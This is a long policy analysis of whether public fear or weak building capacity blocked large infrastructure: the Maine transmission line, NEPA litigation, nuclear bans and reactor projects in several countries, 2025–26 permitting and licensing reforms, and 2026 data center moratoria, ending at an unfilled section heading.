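The commission approved the Maine line in 2019, and two other state agencies approved it in 2020. The last major federal permit came in January 2021, and construction began that month. Opponents disliked cutting a new 53-mile corridor through forest, the unpopular local utility behind the project, and sending most of the power to another state. Companies that owned competing power plants spent more than $20 million campaigning against the line. In November 2021, 59 percent of voters backed a law to stop it, and work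 halted.

The developer had already spent several hundred million dollars. In 2022 Maine's highest court ruled that the new law could not stop the project if the developer had done substantial construction in good faith before the vote. In April 2023 a jury unanimously found that it had. Work resumed in August, and the line began commercial operation in January 2026.

The process took 100 months: about 40 for approvals, 21 for the shutdown and 39 for construction. The estimated cost rose from $950 million to about $1.5 billion. Crews could evidently build the line once they were allowed to, so we can infer little about their skill from the delay. Fear played a small part at most. The project survived because construction had begun before the vote. A developer still waiting for a permit would probably have lost.

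### Which projects end up in court

Maine's voters used a referendum, but opponents of large projects more often sue over the federal environmental review. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, examined 355 projects that completed an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. These statements are the most thorough type of review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Opponents challenged 28 percent of the projects in court before construction, and 89 percent of those suits claimed a NEPA violation.

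| Type of project | Share that ended up in court |
|---|---|
| Solar farms | Nearly two-thirds |
| Pipelines | 50% |
| Wind farms | 38% |
| Transmission lines | 31% |

A project can attract plenty of lawsuits just by changing a place that someone cares about, even if it frightens few people. Solar farms, for example, were not the least-sued projects. Many of those in this group were on public land in the desert, where conservationists worried about tortoises and tribes about sacred places. An earlier version of the study, *Environmental Litigation on Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, also found that opponents sued over light rail at nearly twice the rate of new highways.

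The exact ranking of project types is less reliable. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* covers renewable projects above 20 megawatts that completed a NEPA review between 2009 and 2023. Among those with a full impact statement, opponents challenged nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects in court, while Bennon and Wilson found more challenges to solar than to wind. The groups of projects are small and cover different years. If about half of a sample of 25 projects went to court, the 95 percent confidence interval for the litigation rate would run from roughly 30 to 70 percent.

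Bennon and Wilson's sample also leaves out most of the ways a project can fail. It excludes projects that developers gave up on before the review was finished, and projects on private land that needed no federal permit. Most projects that do need a federal permit are left out too, because they get a shorter review. The Maine line was one of them, so neither the referendum nor the federal lawsuit over its permits would count. A low litigation rate for power lines therefore doesn't mean that states and landowners let them through easily.

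The sample also can't show how much delay the lawsuits caused. Bennon and Wilson found that energy sectors with more private money faced more lawsuits and cancellations than highways and railways, which depend more on public money. Yet those energy sectors got their permits much faster and completed a larger share of their projects.

Some of the harm from a lawsuit comes before anyone files it. IFP's *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* argues that the law makes developers uncertain and weakens the agencies that run the reviews, and that these effects are hard to measure. An agency that expects to be sued has a reason to write longer documents and study remote possibilities. The Clean Air Task Force (CATF 2025), an environmental group, replies that NEPA is not the main obstacle to clean energy and transmission. For long transmission lines, that view fits the history of state vetoes and disputes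 over who pays.

Environmental review can't account for the whole delay to a huge Wyoming wind farm, so this popular example should carry less weight than it does. *SCOTUS Reins in NEPA*, an article by the law firm Holland & Hart, repeats an estimate that NEPA delays stretched the project's approval to 18 years. The government approved the site in 2012, four years after the proposal, and the first phase of turbines in 2017. The developer also needed new long-distance lines to deliver the power.

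Opponents also sued over Vogtle's license, and lost in 2013. The important difference between reactors and the other projects may be what would satisfy opponents. Someone who dislikes a power line may accept it on another route or underground, and a fishing group may accept a dam with a good fish ladder. A better location won't satisfy someone who thinks nuclear power is unacceptable anywhere. Lawsuit counts don't show this difference, because a suit over a fish ladder counts the same as one meant to end an industry.

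### Power lines in Germany and China

Germany shows that a single national approval does not guarantee speed. In 2011 it gave its federal network regulator authority over lines that cross state borders. SuedLink, a line of about 700 kilometers meant to carry wind power from the north to the industrial south, was supposed to open in 2022. Residents along the route protested against tall pylons, and Bavaria's government took their side. In 2015 the national parliament gave underground cables priority for such lines, so engineers had to plan the route again. SuedLink is now due in 2028 and will cost about €10 billion.

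That resembles the compromise over Interstate 696 in Detroit, where the state put the highway below ground level to satisfy the neighbors. There too, the opponents mostly objected to the view and the loss of property value, and the government spent a lot of money to end their opposition.

China built a line more than four times as long in about three years. Construction began in January 2016, and the line entered operation in 2019. It runs about 3,300 kilometers from Changji, in the far west, to Guquan, near the east coast. It operates at 1,100 kilovolts, the highest voltage of any line in the world. A state company plans, finances and builds such lines once the national government approves them, and landowners have little chance to hold out.

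The International Energy Agency estimated in 2023 that new grid projects often take 5 to 15 years to plan, approve and complete, compared with 1 to 5 years for a wind or solar project. Approval and equipment supply both contribute to the delay. The agency reported in 2025 that buyers were waiting two to three years for cables and up to four years for large transformers, so projects that got permits faster would sometimes only wait longer for parts.

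### New rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the environmental reviews that opponents of large projects had relied on for half a century. The case, Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted regulators for not studying the railway's wider effects, including refining the oil on the Gulf Coast. The justices overturned that ruling 8–0, the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* reported. Justice Kavanaugh called NEPA, the law that requires the reviews, "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

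Agencies now have to study only the project in front of them, and courts have to give them more room to decide how. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites the Court's example that an agency reviewing a pipeline need not study the effects of a new power plant the pipeline might someday lead to. The firm expects shorter reviews and fewer successful lawsuits. The decision does not change state siting approvals, and it would not have prevented the vote in Maine.

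Congress went further at the end of 2026 with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which changes four environmental laws and gives the federal government more authority over interstate power lines. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19 (EconoTimes, *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law*, 2026), and the House passed it 249–176 on December 1. President Trump signed it two days later (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

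The act exempts projects with little federal involvement from NEPA and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The usual limit for suing a federal agency is six years. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) adds that reviews must finish within one or two years, and that large computing customers must pay for transmission built for them. Congress had set deadlines of the same length in 2023. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a supporter's summary of the bill as introduced, describes the deadlines as enforceable and says the bill would make permits harder to revoke.

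Most House Democrats voted against the act, although renewable energy groups supported it (Geman, 2026, *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*). Tribes feared that agencies would not consult them properly, and conservation groups thought local communities would lose influence. Some of what they feared is how the act is meant to work, since a shorter deadline for lawsuits helps builders by limiting what opponents can do.

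Hydropower companies want further changes to licensing. One bill introduced in 2026 would limit the conditions that agencies can attach to a license to those directly related to a project's effects. In *Congressman Bentz Introduces Hydropower Licensing Affordability Act*, a statement from Rep. Cliff Bentz's office, Malcolm Woolf, who heads the industry's trade association, says that regulators now use licenses to get items from their own wish lists and that 16,000 megawatts of hydropower are awaiting renewal. LPPC, a group of large public utilities, explains that the bill would amend the two sections of the law that let agencies set terms for federal land and fish passage. Water Power Magazine describes another bill on state water certification. These changes would mainly help existing dams stay open and wouldn't create new sites for dams.

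For power lines, the new federal siting authority probably matters more than the faster reviews, because the states were the main obstacle. It is uncertain whether officials will use it, since FERC never used the old one in two decades. If they do, the act will allow a rough test of the two explanations. Its changes to environmental review apply to both reactors and power lines, so if long lines are built and reactors with willing buyers still aren't, that would suggest general permitting is a smaller part of the nuclear problem. The test would have to account for the separate changes to reactor rules and the different costs of the two technologies.

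## Bans on plants that could be built, and support for plants that could not

Austria's only nuclear power plant was already built when voters rejected it in 1978, so faster permits would not have helped. Several other countries could also get reactors built but chose to stop. In the United States since 2005 and Britain since 2008, governments have wanted reactors but companies have struggled to build them.

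### A finished reactor in Austria

A conservative government approved the Zwentendorf plant, on the Danube about 50 kilometers from Vienna, in 1969. It was to be the first of three, according to *Nuclear Power Plants in Austria*, a page by the national museum of contemporary history (hdgö). Construction began in April 1972 and took about six years. Hardly anyone objected at first. *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, Bayer's history of Austria's rejection of nuclear power, cites surveys from the early 1970s in which more than half of the people in the region favored the plant and over 30 percent were indifferent.

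Opposition spread after 1975, and the government made it worse. In late 1976 the government held public meetings where experts were supposed to calm people's worries, but opponents filled the halls, and the national media reported ordinary citizens loudly challenging the scientists. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, did not want to start the reactor without the support of the main opposition party, the conservative ÖVP. Most of the ÖVP still favored nuclear power, but its leader broke off talks in the summer of 1978, saying safety questions remained open. Kreisky then called a referendum, which polls suggested the government would win easily. Shortly before the vote, he hinted that he would resign if the government lost.

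On November 5, 1978, 50.5 percent of voters opposed starting the reactor. hdgö's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant* puts the margin at about 30,000 votes. If 15,000 people, about half a percent of voters, had switched sides, the plant would have opened. Any influence that moved that many voters was therefore decisive, whether fear of radiation, party loyalty or a wish to be rid of Kreisky.

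Bayer thinks party politics decided the result. The ÖVP told its supporters to follow their consciences, and many voters in its strongholds stayed home. The regional results also point to fear. Vorarlberg, in the far west, had fought a planned Swiss reactor just across the border, and 84 percent of its voters voted no. But Vienna, a Social Democratic city much closer to Zwentendorf, voted 55 percent in favor. Fear seems to have made the reactor a political issue, and the parties' quarrel then turned a likely yes into a narrow no.

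Parliament unanimously banned nuclear power within six weeks of the referendum. Public opinion soon moved back in favor of the plant, but both big parties had agreed that only another referendum could reverse the ban. A 1985 proposal to hold one failed to win the required two-thirds majority in parliament, according to the Dutch anti-nuclear archive Laka (1995). NPP Zwentendorf's *After the referendum* reports that the owners had spent 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion) by the time they agreed to liquidate the company that year. Chernobyl ended any remaining chance of opening the plant, and Austria passed a constitutional law against nuclear power in 1999.

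Austria's nuclear ban covered every site in the country, but utilities could still build other kinds of power plants. They built a coal plant a few kilometers from Zwentendorf, partly to use the existing power lines, and opened it in the mid-1980s. In December 1984 protesters occupied a Danube wetland at Hainburg, and the government gave up the hydroelectric plant planned there. The protesters objected to a dam in that particular wetland, and in 1991 Viennese voters approved another Danube power plant, at Freudenau, which opened in 1998.

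### South Korea changes its mind twice

In June 2017 South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, promised to build no more reactors and to let the existing ones close as they aged. He cited Fukushima and the risk of earthquakes. A strong one had struck near several reactors the previous September. A lack of building capacity doesn't explain the policy, since South Korean companies built reactors cheaply at home and were finishing the Barakah reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

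The government also halted work on two reactors at Shin-Kori that were nearly 30 percent complete, and asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to continue. The panel studied the arguments for a month, then debated them over a final weekend. In October, 59.5 percent voted to finish the reactors, though 53 percent also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Construction resumed after a halt of about three months. The vote suggests the public was less frightened than the government's policy implied, at least once people had heard both sides and considered the money already spent.

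Reactors still in planning did worse. The government dropped plans for six, including Shin Hanul 3 and 4, where preparations were well advanced. Yoon Suk-yeol won the presidency in 2022 after promising to reverse the phase-out, and regulators approved the two Shin Hanul reactors in September 2024. RenewEconomy lists South Korea among the three countries that began building a reactor in 2025. The Shin Hanul reactors should open in 2032 and 2033, so a policy that lasted five years delayed them by about ten. The government after Yoon's, from Moon's own party, confirmed in January 2026 that it would build two more large reactors.

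### Italy, Germany and Taiwan

Italy voted against nuclear power twice, each time soon after an accident. In November 1987, 19 months after Chernobyl, between 70 and 80 percent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on three technical questions. Italy closed its working reactors, abandoned two under construction at Montalto di Castro, and put a fossil-fuel plant there instead. According to AI Impacts, a later government called this a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, though that government wanted to build reactors and had a reason to choose a high figure. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94 percent of voters rejected its plan. The current government approved a draft law in 2025 to allow reactors again.

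Germany closed plants that were already running, so its ability to build was irrelevant. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a slow phase-out around 2000, and Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After the Fukushima accident, her government reversed course, shutting the oldest reactors within days and setting a 2022 deadline for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis.

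The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the costs and benefits of Germany closing about half of its reactors. According to AI Impacts' summary, replacing the reactors' electricity cost $1.6 billion a year in operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and air pollution killed an extra 1,100 people a year. The benefit was $0.2 billion a year in avoided nuclear waste and accident risk. Even without counting the deaths, that benefit would have to be 17 times as large to match the operating and climate costs. Supporters of the phase-out reply that it also pushed Germany to build wind and solar power faster, a benefit that is harder to measure in dollars.

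Taiwan's Lungmen plant is harder to classify because fear stopped it, but only after slow construction had left it unfinished for years. The state utility began building two reactors there in 1999, and a new government stopped the work in 2000, then let it resume a few months later. Design changes and disputes with contractors delayed the plant further, and it was still unfinished when the Fukushima accident happened. After mass protests, the government halted construction in 2014 and mothballed the plant the next year, when it had cost more than $9 billion. In 2021 voters narrowly rejected a proposal to revive it. At the usual South Korean pace, both reactors would have opened several years before Fukushima.

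Taiwan closed its last working reactor in May 2025. In a referendum three months later, 74 percent of those who voted supported restarting it if it was safe, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

### China keeps its reactors on the coast

China's cabinet, the State Council, froze approvals for nuclear plants five days after the Fukushima tsunami. Companies were then preparing more than 20 inland plants, according to Dialogue Earth's *Drought and earthquakes pose enormous risk to China's nuclear plans*. The freeze ended in October 2012, but only for the coast. Lyu (2014), in *Experts*, reports that the State Council suspended inland projects until 2015 because it considered the risks higher there. As of 2026, China still has no commercial reactor in an inland province. On July 31, 2026, the government approved eight more reactors, as World Nuclear News' *China approves construction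 of eight more reactors* (2026) reports. All are in coastal provinces. Caixin's *Beijing Clears Eight New Reactors as China Accelerates Nuclear Buildout* (2026) puts their expected total cost at about $24 billion, which is less than two reactors at Vogtle cost.

Fear was one reason for keeping reactors out of China's interior. A dispute over a proposed plant at Pengze, on the Yangtze, stirred anti-nuclear feeling across the country, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's nuclear expansion threatened by public unease*. Inland plants also need river water for cooling, which can run short in a drought, and an accident could contaminate the drinking water of cities downstream. Local veto points didn't cause the holdup, since inland officials wanted the tax revenue and jobs and pressed the central government to restart the projects.

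The policy has mainly changed where China builds. The country had 64 operable reactors and 39 under construction on October 1, 2026, according to World Nuclear Association's *China* (2026). Still, it missed its capacity targets for 2020 and 2025, and Energy Connects' *China Keeps Pushing Nuclear Power With Ambitious Growth Target* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to disruption after Fukushima and supply problems after the pandemic. The inland policy may limit construction more in future, because coastal land is getting scarce, as CSIS's *China’s Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* points out.

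### American and British governments that wanted reactors

In 2005 Congress offered the first new American reactors a tax credit, federal loan guarantees and insurance against delays caused by regulators or lawsuits. Companies applied for licenses to build more than two dozen reactors but started building only four, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The others are poor evidence of weak building capacity, because cheap shale gas and a recession removed much of the reason to build them.

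Both projects that went ahead had firm support from their state governments. When Georgia's regulators approved the Vogtle reactors in 2009, they were expected to cost about $14 billion and open in 2016 and 2017. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017 because of its losses on the two projects, and Georgia's regulators voted that December to continue building Vogtle. The Vogtle reactors opened in July 2023 and April 2024, seven years late, for about $35 billion.

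In 2007 South Carolina passed a law letting utilities charge customers for a reactor during construction. The owners of V.C. Summer had spent about $9 billion when they abandoned the project, four months after Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy. Voters had not rejected it, and no regulator had withdrawn its license. Two executives of the main owner later went to prison for misleading the public about the project's progress. In December 2025 the other owner, a state utility, agreed with the investment company Brookfield to study whether to finish the reactors.

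Britain's government invited companies to build new reactors in 2008, and all three main parties had accepted the policy by 2013. In 2011 the government named eight sites where plants might open by the end of 2025, but none opened by then. Companies dropped several projects because they could not agree with the government on how to pay for them. Hinkley Point C, which the French state utility EDF is building, is the furthest along. In 2007 an EDF executive predicted that it would be supplying electricity by Christmas 2017.

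Hinkley Point C received planning permission in 2013, but EDF did not commit to it until 2016, after the government had guaranteed a price for its electricity for 35 years. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactor in December 2018. In 2016 EDF expected to spend £18 billion (in 2015 prices) and open the first unit in 2025. It now expects to spend about £35 billion in the same prices and open the unit around 2030. On that schedule, the plant will first produce electricity about 22 years after the government's invitation, following ten years of preparation and about 12 of construction.

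### Whether the old rules count as fear

Politicians who support nuclear power still have to work with rules that earlier governments made. EDF says British regulations required 7,000 changes to the Hinkley Point C design, which France had already accepted, adding 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete. If public fear produced those rules, it partly explains the plant's problems, even though most British politicians want it built. American companies lost the skills to build reactors because they didn't start one for 35 years. If fear caused that gap, the mistakes at Vogtle were also a delayed result of fear.

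The argument is strong, but it depends on what caused the gap. American reactor orders collapsed in 1975, mainly because demand for electricity slowed. Britain stopped after opening Sizewell B in 1995, largely because gas plants were much cheaper and privatization of the electricity industry had revealed how expensive its reactors were. Fear probably lengthened the American gap, but companies would have lost many of their skills even without it.

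The argument that weak building capacity stalled nuclear power rests on comparisons between projects built under roughly the same rules. China's Sanmen plant has nearly the same reactors as Vogtle, including most of the safety features that came from decades of American regulation, yet it cost less than a quarter as much. American inspectors may have enforced the rules more strictly on site, so past fear of nuclear power could still explain some of the gap, but Sanmen's low cost makes it hard to blame Vogtle's high cost on the design requirements.

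In Britain, High Speed 2, a railway from London to Birmingham, is a useful comparison with nuclear plants because it involves no radioactive material. Parliament approved it in 2017, with trains due to run in 2026. The government has since canceled the northern sections and admitted that even 2033 is unrealistic. At the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, fish protection cost about £700 million, according to the British government's 2025 review of nuclear regulation. Opponents of dams have won similar protections in the United States. In both countries, weak building capacity seems to explain better than fear why the projects went so badly after approval. Past fear more plausibly helps explain why the designs were complicated and the suppliers inexperienced in the first place.

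### The American licensing orders of 2025

President Trump signed four executive orders on May 23, 2025, on the assumption that regulation was the problem. The orders required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations, including the radiation dose rule that the commission proposed dropping in 2026. They also set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. A separate program let the Department of Energy authorize test reactors itself, and three were supposed to start up by July 4, 2026.

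Licensing has sped up. In December 2025 the commission finished a safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming that had taken about 18 months. The whole Vogtle review took four years, but the two aren't fully comparable, since TerraPower asked only for permission to build and needs a second license to operate. World Nuclear News reported on July 24, 2026, that Oklo, another reactor developer, had clearance to start a test reactor. But Nye notes in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* that the United States had 94 reactors and none under construction at the beginning of 2026. One year is too short to judge the orders by that figure.

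But Vogtle's timetable suggests a limit to what faster licensing can do. The project took 16 years from its application in 2008 to the opening of its second reactor, and construction took 11 of those years. Cutting the license review from four years to 18 months would have saved two and a half years.

*Nuclear-Powered AI*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, objects that the orders undo a deliberate reform. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s because the same agency was promoting reactors and judging their safety, and the Department of Energy now has both jobs. The department has also reportedly rewritten safety and security directives in secret. The article predicts that hasty deregulation will provoke lawsuits and a backlash that later delay reactors. States still have power over water permits and utility spending, and cities and counties still control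 zoning. An accident at a reactor approved this way would probably frighten people more than one at a plant that had passed the older review.

### Comparing the two kinds of stop

| Country | What stopped or slowed building | How quickly | What later political support achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum and ban | Six weeks from vote to law | Nothing |
| Italy | Referendum | 19 months after Chernobyl | A second rejection in 2011; a draft law in 2025 |
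| Germany | Government decision and law | Months after Fukushima | Nothing so far |
| Taiwan | Government decision | Three years after Fukushima | A vote in 2025 that fell short of the required turnout |
| South Korea | President's policy | Weeks after taking office | Construction resumed within eight years |
| China | Freeze on approvals | Five days after Fukushima | Coastal building resumed; inland building did not |
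| United States | No ban | Gradual | Two reactors in the 19 years after the 2005 subsidies |
| Britain | No ban | Gradual | No reactor opened in 18 years |

Countries that stopped reactors out of fear or politics did so by open decision, usually nationwide and often within months. An election can reverse such a decision, as it did in South Korea. The American and British governments had no comparable decision to reverse. They offered money and approvals, but the projects still ran late because political support could not supply trained welders or finished designs.

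A ban that lasts long enough also destroys the ability to build. Friedrich Merz, Germany's chancellor since 2025, has called the phase-out a mistake, but the utilities are already dismantling the reactors and don't want to run them again. South Korea recovered more easily because its companies kept working, both on the Shin-Kori reactors and abroad, during its five-year phase-out policy.

These cases could easily exaggerate the power of fear, because a finished reactor that never runs gets more attention than a country that builds reactors despite public fear. Mattsson (2014), in *Abrupt Changes in Nuclear Power Development*, tried to avoid this bias by matching countries that cut back after accidents with similar ones that didn't, such as West Germany with France and Japan. The most important differences were how much a country depended on imported energy and how centralized its government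 was. Austria had rivers and Germany had coal, so both could act on fear more easily than France could. The date of the comparison also matters, since Mattsson counted South Korea among the countries that had kept building three years before it announced its phase-out.

Sorting the cases this way can also understate the effect of fear. Bans are easy to attribute to fear because governments announce them and give reasons. But fear can also raise costs over decades, through stricter inspections and lawsuits at each plant. No government announces that, so in the table it would look the same as weak building capacity.

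## Opposition to data centers in 2025 and 2026

A data center is a building full of computers, which may train and run AI models or do older jobs such as storing email. Companies built data centers for decades without much public argument. In 2026, two state legislatures voted to stop approving large ones, and two governors separately ordered pauses. These measures resemble the bans on reactors if fear of AI was behind them, but are more like the fights over highways, dams and power lines if people mainly objected to huge buildings and rising electricity bills.

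### State and federal measures

Maine's legislature was the first to act, voting in April 2026 to stop the state and its towns from approving data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. The votes were 79–62 in the House and 21–13 in the Senate, according to the Sun Journal. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, a committee's version of the bill, defines a data center as any facility that mainly holds equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, without mentioning AI. A new council would have looked for ways to protect electricity customers, the grid and the environment.

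Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. In a letter published by the Maine Governor's Office (2026), she called a moratorium appropriate but objected that lawmakers had refused to exempt a $550 million data center at a closed paper mill in Jay. The developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, and local officials wanted the jobs. Mills accepted a data center on a better site, just as people who dislike a power line will often accept one in a better location. Someone who feared AI itself would have no reason to prefer a data center in an old paper mill.

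The national bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 is very different. The Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with 16 findings about what executives and scientists have said and plan to do. Fifteen concern AI and automation, including lost jobs, mass surveillance and human extinction, and one of these quotes Elon Musk's claim that "AI is far more dangerous than nukes". The remaining finding, about Meta's data center in Louisiana, concerns land and electricity.

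The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would halt construction and upgrades at sites of any size used for AI "at scale", and at sites above 20 megawatts with the dense or liquid-cooled equipment typical of AI. The halt would last until Congress required federal approval of AI products before their release, protected workers from displacement and let communities reject data centers, among other conditions. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a statement from Bernie Sanders's office, openly presents the bill as a way to slow AI development. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, but *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, an Associated Press story published by PBS, described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

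On June 4, New York's legislature passed a one-year data center moratorium, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop new permits for data centers above 20 megawatts, create separate electricity and water rates for them, require public hearings and make their operators invest in the host community. In the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, complained of higher energy bills, pollution and technology companies that write their own rules.

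Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on July 14 instead of signing the bill. The order paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Hochul said the state needed time to protect communities, the grid, land and water, and to limit noise, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, expected her to veto the bill by the end of the year. The bill had yet to reach her on December 2, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

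Texas usually welcomes energy projects and builds them quickly, but its governor, Greg Abbott, also ordered a pause. On August 3 he told regulators and the grid operator to audit every data center waiting for a connection and to approve no more until they had finished. According to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, Abbott wanted to keep the grid stable and wrote that "Texans must come first". The audit's questions for developers cover water use, cooling technology, tax breaks and ownership, none of which concerns what the computers will do.

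| Measure | Data centers covered | Main reasons given | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill | 20 MW or more | Electricity rates, grid, environment | Vetoed in April |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | AI sites of any size, and some others above 20 MW | Jobs, surveillance and extinction, as well as bills and the environment | Introduced, with little chance of passing |
| New York bill | Above 20 MW | Bills, water, pollution | Awaiting the governor's decision |
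| New York order | 50 MW or more | Grid, water, land, noise | In force |
| Texas order | All those seeking a grid connection | Grid stability | Audit due for completion in December |

Judging by these stated reasons, which may not be officials' real ones, the state measures are ordinary infrastructure politics and the federal bill is an attempt to restrain AI. States have clear authority over land, water and utility rates, but much less over what technology companies develop, so a resident who fears AI has good reason to object to a data center's water use at a zoning hearing.

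Nuclear opponents had the same incentive. Federal law left radiation safety to the national government, so California defended its 1976 moratorium on new reactors as an economic measure. The state said reactors without a permanent place for their waste might become too expensive to run. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 and declined to look for a hidden motive.

### Local moratoria and who counts them

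Most of the restrictions in force are local. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers, as Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Lawmakers proposed statewide moratoria in 15 states during the 2025–26 sessions, according to a North Dakota Legislature document that cites the National Conference of State Legislatures. States Newsroom had found 11 such states in March, in *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026).

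Voters have sometimes gone further than their representatives. In June 2026, residents of Monterey Park, California, voted 86 to 14 percent to ban data centers, including one that was almost ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*. The article also says that protests elsewhere rarely succeed.

In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a developer planned a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, voters there approved, by 66 to 34 percent, a measure requiring a public vote before the city creates any special tax district worth $10 million or more. The measure also applies to factories and shopping centers, so a dispute over one AI project has given residents a new way to block large projects of any kind. The "citizen voice" laws of the 1970s had a similar effect.

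Some places have banned data centers that nobody had proposed. Mansfield, Massachusetts, passed a ban without any interest from developers, according to Bisnow, a real estate news outlet. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several more examples. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031, citing its limited water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, paused approvals after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring town.

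Solar and wind farms, which few people fear, have prompted bans similar to those on data centers, so a ban passed where no project has been proposed does not necessarily show hostility to the technology rather than an ordinary local dispute. Columbia University's Sabin Center found at least 395 local restrictions on renewable energy, in 41 states, that were severe enough to block projects by the end of 2023. Several California towns also paused approvals of new warehouses after residents complained about truck traffic and diesel fumes. In Frederick County, Maryland, residents have fought both data centers and a proposed 67-mile power line that would help supply data centers in Virginia.

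The money at stake is harder to measure than the number of bans. Press coverage of Data Center Watch's report on the second quarter of 2026 put the value of disrupted projects at $68 billion. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, sells reports on political risk, which are worth more to customers if the risk looks large. Heatmap, a news outlet that also sells developers data on local opposition, counted at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. The projects canceled in 2025 would have used about 4.7 gigawatts. Cancellations are a better measure than disruptions, because a company can still build a delayed project later. But a developer may blame local opposition for the cancellation of a project that never had a customer or a power supply.

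### What people object to

In Gallup's 2026 poll, seven in ten Americans opposed a local AI data center, well above the share who opposed a local reactor. The opponents came from both parties and included more than 60 percent of Republicans. Data centers can't melt down, so fear of accidents can't explain why they are less popular than reactors. Either complaints about size, noise and bills are enough to produce that much opposition, or people dislike AI in particular.

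Gallup asked specifically about AI data centers, so its result can't separate opposition to AI from opposition to data centers. NY Renews, a coalition that campaigned for New York's moratorium, says a poll by Embold Research found that at least seven in ten people would oppose a data center near their home. If Embold's question didn't mention AI, the similar result suggests that mentioning it makes little difference. But two pollsters can get similar results for unrelated reasons, and many people in 2026 probably assumed that any new data center was for AI.

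Campaign groups tend to emphasize the physical data centers and their effect on energy bills. Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* begins with the one in four New Yorkers who can't afford their energy bills. NYPIRG, another advocacy group in the state, lists cost, cooling water, electronic waste, noise and air pollution among its concerns.

The complaint about bills has some basis. PJM runs the power grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and pays power plants to guarantee that enough capacity will be available. Its independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of those guarantees for one year. If customers pay all of it, each of the region's 67 million people will pay about $140 on average. Making data centers pay for their own transmission, as the new federal permitting law does, won't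 stop their demand from raising the price of power.

Some opponents complain that data centers employ few people once they open. The Jay project would have created at least 100 permanent jobs for a $550 million investment, or up to $5.5 million per job. The same complaint could apply to any automated factory. Another complaint, and the one behind the Sanders bill, is that the AI inside the buildings will replace workers all over the country. Moving a data center or quieting its fans would not prevent that. Construction unions, however, tend to support data centers. The head of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union said New York's moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs".

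Distrust of technology firms is harder to classify, because it is neither fear of AI nor the usual complaint about large projects. NY Renews attacked "a few tech oligarchs" as well as energy bills, and Gonzalez said Big Tech had benefited from too little regulation. People who think this way might accept the same building from a hospital or a university, and they wouldn't make this complaint about a subway.

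Data centers got bigger as AI became more prominent, so the timing of the opposition doesn't establish its cause. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* reports that most concerns are about hyperscale data centers, which have at least 5,000 servers, and developers propose them more often as demand for AI grows. A town that ignored a 10-megawatt data center in 2015 and fought a 500-megawatt one in 2026 may have been reacting to the size, to AI or to both.

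### An experiment that could separate AI from the building

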